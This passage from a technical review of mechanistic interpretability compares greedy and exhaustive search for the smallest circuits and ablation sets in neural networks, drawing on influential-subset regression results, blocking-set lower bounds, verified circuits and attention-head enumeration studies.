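### The same problem with training data

Statisticians face a similar problem when they ask which few training points, if removed, would change a fitted result the most. In linear regression, a formula gives the exact effect of removing any set of points, so it is possible to prove when greedy search fails. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways one-shot ranking fails even when the effect of removing each individual point is known exactly.

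They call the first amplification. Suppose the data contain $c$ identical copies of a point with leverage $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point pulls the fitted line toward itself. Then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all }c\text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

For two copies with $h=0.4$, the ratio is 6. As long as one copy remains, it keeps the line in place, much as one working input keeps an OR gate active. One-shot ranking may therefore prefer two other points that have larger separate effects but a smaller joint effect.

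The second is cancellation, where two points each have a positive effect when removed alone, but removing both has less effect than removing only one. Re-scoring handles this case. Hu and colleagues prove that, under their model of the data, greedy search with refitting finds the best set of two points if that set contains the most influential single point. Under amplification, the best set may not contain that point, and re-scoring can't undo the first choice. In their experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, re-scoring beat one-shot ranking at every set size. They also argue that the effect is unlikely to be submodular, because a second-order approximation to it generally isn't.

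Even so, interactions don't always make the exact problem hard. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve it efficiently for a single regression coefficient, using the fact that the effect of removing a set $S$ is a ratio:

$$f(S)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}{T-\sum_{i\in S}c_i}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the square of point $i$'s input, $w_i$ is its input times its residual (its distance above or below the fitted line), and $T$ is the sum of all the $c_i$. Suppose there are four points with $T=10$, and we want to remove two.

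| Point | w | c | Effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.22 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.17 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0.17 |
| D | −4 | 1 | −0.44 |

Greedy search removes A first. Even with exact re-scoring, its best next step is to remove B or C, for an effect of 0.6. Removing B and C together has an effect of 1.0.

Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the best ratio, ranks all the points by $w_i+\eta c_i$, and takes the top $k$. It then sets $\eta$ to this set's ratio and ranks all the points again. Starting from $\eta=0$, it takes A and B, whose ratio is 0.6. With $\eta=0.6$, the scores are 2.6 for A and 3.4 for each of B and C, so it switches to B and C, whose ratio is 1.0. With $\eta=1.0$, the top two stay the same, so the algorithm stops. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that it always ends at a best set of size $k$.

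Like DSI, the algorithm re-ranks every candidate in each round and can drop an earlier choice. Its guarantee depends on the ratio, which turns the problem into a series of additive ones. A deep network's output generally doesn't have that form as a function of the edits.

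## Comparing greedy search with exhaustive search

To learn how much larger a greedy flip set in a deep network is than the minimum, researchers have to test the smaller sets or rule them out another way.

The table shows how long it would take to test every set of attention heads of a given size on one prompt at 1,000 runs per second. A model as large as Llama would run more slowly.

| Heads per set | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Time | Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) | Time |
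|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 487,344 | 8 minutes | 178 million | 2 days |
| 4 | 17.2 million | 4.8 hours | 45.5 billion | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 481,008,528 | 5.6 days | 9.3 trillion | 294 years |

Proving that a flip set of five heads is the smallest requires testing only the sets of up to four heads, which takes about five hours for GPT-2 small. Exhaustive comparison is therefore feasible for small sets of heads in a small model, but not for the 86,016 candidate neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, which form about $4\times10^{22}$ sets of five.

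Researchers have avoided the heavy computation of an exhaustive search in four ways. They search only a small pool of candidates, use a very small network, build a network around a circuit they already know, or prove a lower bound on the size of the smallest set without testing every set.

### Lower bounds from blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to prove lower bounds for sufficient circuits. A blocking set is a group of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. If the test is monotone, we can check whether a group is a blocking set in one run, by removing it from the full model and testing whether the rest still works. Every circuit that avoids the group lies inside the rest, so if the rest fails, all of those circuits fail too.

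Suppose a model has components a, b and c, and works only if a works and at least one of b and c does.

| Removed | Does the rest work? | Blocking set? |
|---|---|---|
| a | no | yes |
| b | yes | no |
| c | yes | no |
| b and c | no | yes |

Any other blocking set contains {a} or {b, c}, so it adds no new requirement. A working circuit must include a and at least one of b and c. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The smallest hitting sets for {a} and {b, c} are {a, b} and {a, c}, which are also the smallest working circuits.

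Under a monotone test, a set of components is a working circuit exactly when it hits every blocking set. Every working circuit hits every blocking set by definition. For the converse, suppose a set $C$ hits every blocking set but doesn't work. Then removing everything outside $C$ breaks the model, so the components outside $C$ form a blocking set. $C$ contains none of these components, which contradicts the assumption that it hits every blocking set.

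A few blocking sets are enough for a lower bound. In the example, testing only single removals shows that {a} is a blocking set, so the minimum is at least one. {a} alone doesn't work when tested. Finding the blocking set {b, c} raises the bound to two, and since {a, b} works, the minimum is exactly two.

Hadad and colleagues' algorithm follows the same steps. It tests the removal of single components, then pairs, then triples, skipping any group that contains a known blocking set. After each size it computes a smallest hitting set, and it stops if that set works. Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-complete, but modern solvers often do it quickly, and it requires no further runs of the network. Suppose greedy deletion keeps 15 of 34 neurons. Ruling out every circuit of 14 neurons directly takes 1.39 billion tests, while testing the removal of groups of up to three neurons takes at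 most 6,579. However, the lower bound from these tests may be less than 15, in which case it doesn't prove that 15 is the minimum.

If a circuit "works" when the model keeps its original answer on one prompt, with everything outside the circuit set to fixed replacement values, then the blocking sets are the flip sets, the sets of ablations that change the answer. In the example, the smallest flip set is {a}. Hadad and colleagues also prove the reverse relation, that the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that contains a component from every sufficient circuit. Sufficient circuits therefore give lower bounds on the size of flip sets. If three sufficient circuits share no components with one another, every flip set needs at least three ablations, because two would leave one of the circuits intact.

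This reasoning fails without monotonicity. In the six-node XOR network with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, each of the nodes $v_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ preserves the output on its own. The reasoning would therefore imply that flipping the output takes at least three ablations, but ablating any one of these nodes flips it.

### How greedy deletion compared with the bound

Hadad and colleagues tested the bound on an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier with layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons. (They give the number of candidate units as both 31 and 34, but the layers add up to 34.) They searched for one circuit for each of 50 images. The circuit's logit for the correct digit had to stay within 2.0 of the full model's on every image that differed from the original by at most 0.01 per pixel. This had to hold whatever values the excluded neurons received from images within 0.012 per pixel of the original.

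No finite number of runs can check a condition over a continuous region of inputs, so the researchers used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that proves limits on a network's output over the whole region. It analyzed the model and the circuit as one combined network, which let it bound the difference between their outputs. Searching for blocking sets of up to three neurons took thousands of queries per image, each limited to 30 seconds, spread over 14 parallel workers.

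No circuit was smaller than its bound. In some runs, one pass of greedy deletion produced a circuit that met the bound. If the test is monotone, this proves that the circuit was the smallest possible. In some runs, the hitting set also passed the test. When the greedy circuit was larger than the bound, either the circuit was larger than necessary or the bound was too low, and only a search for larger blocking sets could settle which. Hadad and colleagues plot these results but don't state how many runs met the bound. They excluded one run in which even the empty circuit passed.

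Methods with stronger guarantees took longer to run. Binary search was the fastest but found larger circuits than a deletion pass, which was slower. The hitting-set method was the slowest.

The bounds depend on monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues' condition for monotonicity probably fails here, because the second layer's activations depend on the first layer's, so the bounds may be too high. No circuit fell below its bound, but a few greedy circuits per network are only weak evidence that no smaller circuits do. Verifier timeouts also need care, because counting an unresolved query as a blocking set could make a bound too high.

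Hadad and colleagues also used a network small enough to search exhaustively. TaxiNet, which steers a taxiing aircraft from runway images, has eight filters, so it has only 256 possible circuits. In another experiment, a deletion pass with certified tests took three minutes, or about 22 seconds per filter. At that rate, testing all 256 circuits would take about an hour and a half and would find the true minimum without assuming monotonicity. But they compared greedy circuits with lower bounds only on the digit classifier.

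### Minimal under which test?

The same greedy procedure can produce different circuits if the test changes. Hadad and colleagues ran deletion on four networks with two tests. The first checked the circuit only on a few sampled inputs, usually three images of the same class. The second used the verifier to check every input in a small region around those images. They then used the verifier to see whether the circuits from the first test also held over the region.

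| Network | Candidates | Average size, sampled test | Share that held over the region | Average size, verified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

Excluding the few circuits that the verifier couldn't settle in time, between 53.5% and 90.5% of the circuits from the sampled test failed somewhere in the region. Even if we proved that such a circuit was the smallest for its three images, we would learn little about the smallest circuit for slightly different images. The verified circuits had only about one to three more units on average, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes instead of less than a second.

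The size of a verified circuit also depends on the region and the tolerance. For the digit classifier, widening the region from 0.005 to 0.05 per pixel raised the average size from 14.5 neurons to 28.8. With the region fixed at 0.01, loosening the tolerance from 0.5 to 3.0 logits lowered the average from 22.0 to 12.3. Greedy search can therefore be meaningfully compared with the optimum only if both use the same test. This also applies to flip sets, since a set that flips the answer to one prompt may not flip it after a small change in wording.

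### Every subset of five attention heads

Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, so researchers who want exact answers for these models have to restrict the candidates. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) did this for attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. Quirke used 25 prompts each on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates, times and, as a control, facts.

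The study used three methods.

1. Quirke set each head's output to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. A head's selectivity was the damage to one type of prompt minus the largest damage to any other type. Quirke ranked the heads by selectivity and took the top one, three and five. The study describes this as adding heads greedily, but the scores came from single ablations, so it is closer to one-shot ranking than to forward selection.
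2. Quirke also ablated random groups of heads and used orthogonal matching pursuit to estimate a sparse set of effects. The main test used 256 groups of 32 heads. A second used 1,024 groups of eight, to reduce the side effects of ablating so many heads at once.
3. For each selected set of five, Quirke measured all 31 nonempty subsets.

The top five heads were cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type. Matching pursuit recovered some of the strongest heads in the ranking, including the leading arithmetic head in Qwen and the leading head for number properties in Llama, but it didn't recover all the sets of five. Some disagreement is unsurprising because several Llama and Mistral cases had many heads with small positive effects, and small errors can easily change their order.

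Measuring the subsets confirmed that the selected heads had reproducible effects, but those effects were distributed very differently. The table compares the published damage from single heads with the damage from all five.

| Model and prompts | Most damaging head alone | Sum of five separate effects | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.258 | 0.385 | 0.364 |
| Llama, number properties | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.545 |
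| Mistral, number properties | 0.175 | 0.718 | 0.543 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.877 | 1.062 | 0.951 |

In all four cases, the joint damage is somewhat less than the sum of the individual damages, so these totals show no sign of the synergy seen between name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. But the ranking selects heads that matter individually, so it would leave out a dormant backup.

Selectivity can also fall as heads are added. The first arithmetic head in Mistral has a selectivity of 0.030 on its own, but all five together have −0.002, because they damage another type of prompt slightly more than arithmetic.

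The 31 subsets allow only a limited comparison with greedy search. They can show whether the top three heads are the best three of the five, since there are ten ways to choose three, but they can't test the top five because the pool contains only one set of that size. Quirke used the measurements mainly to describe how much each head contributes and how far the effects depart from additivity, and so doesn't report how often the ranked heads were the best choice.

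Testing every subset of a greedily chosen pool cannot find a smaller set outside that pool. Suppose the five heads with the largest single effects add 0.5 each, and two other heads have no effect alone but a joint effect of 3.0. With a threshold of $\tau=2.0$, testing all 31 nonempty subsets of the five heads correctly finds that the smallest flip set in the pool has four heads, but the true minimum is the two heads outside it. The experiments that tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons have the same limitation.

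A larger pool would help, but the computing time roughly doubles with each added head. Measuring 31 subsets for one model and prompt type took 45 to 90 minutes on one A100 GPU. At the same speed, a pool of ten heads, with 1,023 subsets, would take one to two days.

### Networks with known answers

Another approach starts with a network whose circuit is known. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested two circuits that programmers had written into small transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. To test for superfluous edges, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and measure how much the performance changes. Repeating this shows how much change to expect from removing an irrelevant edge. If removing one of the circuit's own edges has no more effect than that, the edge is probably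 unnecessary.

The two planted circuits fit the researchers' criteria, while the four discovered circuits did so to varying degrees. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the discovered circuits barely changed how well they approximated the model, so those two were clearly not minimal. But passing the test doesn't show that a circuit is the smallest, because the test doesn't search for other circuits. Planting a circuit doesn't show this either, since a smaller set may pass the same test.

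*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between greedy deletion and full enumeration. It studies simulated nervous systems, not trained AI models, but the search problem is the same: find the fewest neurons that preserve a behavior. The researchers first built seven artificial problems with ten units each and tested every subset. The problems included additive effects, a redundant pair and a pair that is needed together. Greedy deletion, which removed the unit whose loss did the least damage at each step, found the smallest working set in all 21 runs. A more elaborate search that removed random bundles of units missed it in 11.

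These problems are easier than they look because, when there are alternative solutions, they are all the same size, so it doesn't matter which one deletion reaches. Suppose that either {a, b} or {c, d, e} is enough, and that removing a unit does no damage while one of the groups is intact. All five first removals then look equally good. With random tie-breaking, deletion removes a or b first two times in five, and it then ends with three units instead of two.

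Greedy deletion also did worse when the number of tests was limited. Mahdavi and colleagues hid a three-neuron oscillator in networks of 40 and 60 neurons and allowed 480 tests. Deletion kept an average of 24 of the 40 neurons and 51 of the 60, while the bundle search kept 6.7 and 21.7. Both methods always kept the three planted neurons, so a benchmark that checked only for those neurons would have scored both methods equally.

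They then examined a published circuit in a simulation of a walking fly. The circuit has 148 of the model's 4,604 neurons, but 145 of these carry the input and output and can't be removed. When any of the other three was missing, the simulated fly didn't walk in any of the 32 tests. No smaller subset of the published circuit works, but checking whether any other pair of neurons could replace those three would take 9.9 million more tests.

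Another search found a circuit of the same size in which a different neuron replaced one of the three. This circuit failed when the average loss in the walking score was limited to 0.05, but passed when the limit was 0.10. Whether the smallest known circuit is unique therefore depends on the tolerance.

Ties are likely to be common in language models too. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a search to find many subset-minimal solutions instead of one. Each proposed set earns credit only for the sets that contain it and no other successful proposal. On logical formulas with 14 variables, where they could list every solution, the search found on average 12.1 of 18.1 minimal sets. A standard method with a size penalty found 1.3.

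Tsui and colleagues then applied their search to the 476 attention heads and neuron blocks of Qwen3-1.7B, using multiple-choice questions from ten subjects. A greedy method like ACDC returned one circuit per subject, while the new search found about nine locally minimal circuits per subject. For one subject, it found 14 circuits that used 189 components in total, only seven of which were in all 14. But they didn't prove that any of these circuits was the smallest, and their test sometimes rejects a larger circuit after accepting a smaller one inside it.

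### How little direct evidence there is

Few studies of trained networks compare a greedy set with an optimum or a lower bound. *MechRL* (2026) reports that, of three heuristic methods, ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of ten behaviors. All three methods' circuits could still be far from the minimum. Some papers acknowledge that their results may not be minimal. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) calls its greedy search result sufficient but "not a formally minimal or unique one", and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) treats every circuit size it reports as an upper bound on the minimum.

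Integer programming could supply the missing comparisons for some networks. *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming* (2020) uses it to train a network with as few neurons as possible, giving each neuron a yes-or-no variable that determines whether it is used. With the weights fixed, a similar program could look for the smallest flip set. Let $z_j=1$ if neuron $j$ is ablated and 0 otherwise, let $x_j$ be its input and $a_j$ its output, and let $s$ be the new answer's logit minus the original's. The problem is then

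$$\min\sum_j z_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_j=(1-z_j)\max(x_j,0)\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad s\ge 0.$$

A solver tracks the best set found so far and a proven lower bound on the size of the smallest set, so its results are useful even if it runs out of time. It also doesn't need monotonicity. But this formulation suits networks built from simple piecewise linear neurons, and attention and normalization in transformers are harder to encode exactly.

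No one seems to have published such a program for edits to a trained network, or a comparison between greedy flip sets and the true minimum over all the heads of a language model.

### A sound comparison

A convincing test of greedy search would follow these steps.

1. Fix the candidate units, the kind of edit, the replacement values, the prompts and $\tau$ before searching. A threshold chosen afterward can make almost any greedy set look optimal.
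2. Use all the candidates if possible. Otherwise, choose the pool without using the scores that guide the greedy search, for example by taking every head in a few layers.
3. Run each greedy method with a stated number of model runs, prune its result, and repeat the search with different tie-breaking or removal orders.
4. Test sets of one edit, then two, and so on, until some size contains a flip set. That size is the minimum. Finish testing all the sets of that size in order to list every tied minimum.
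5. If this takes too long, report the largest size that enumeration has ruled out, or a lower bound from hitting sets or Wolsey's certificate. State whether the bound assumes monotonicity or diminishing returns, since trained networks can violate both.
6. Report the greedy size divided by the minimum for each prompt, including the worst case. With only a lower bound, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the ratio. For example, a greedy set of six and a bound of four mean that the greedy set is at most 1.5 times the minimum.
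7. Measure sets close to the threshold again at higher numerical precision, and show how the list of ties changes with $\tau$.

Exhaustive search is feasible for GPT-2 small. If greedy search finds flip sets of four heads on 100 prompts, testing all the smaller sets takes about 50 million runs, or 14 hours at 1,000 runs per second. Finding every flip set of four heads would take another 20 days on one machine, but the runs are independent, so researchers could divide them among many machines.
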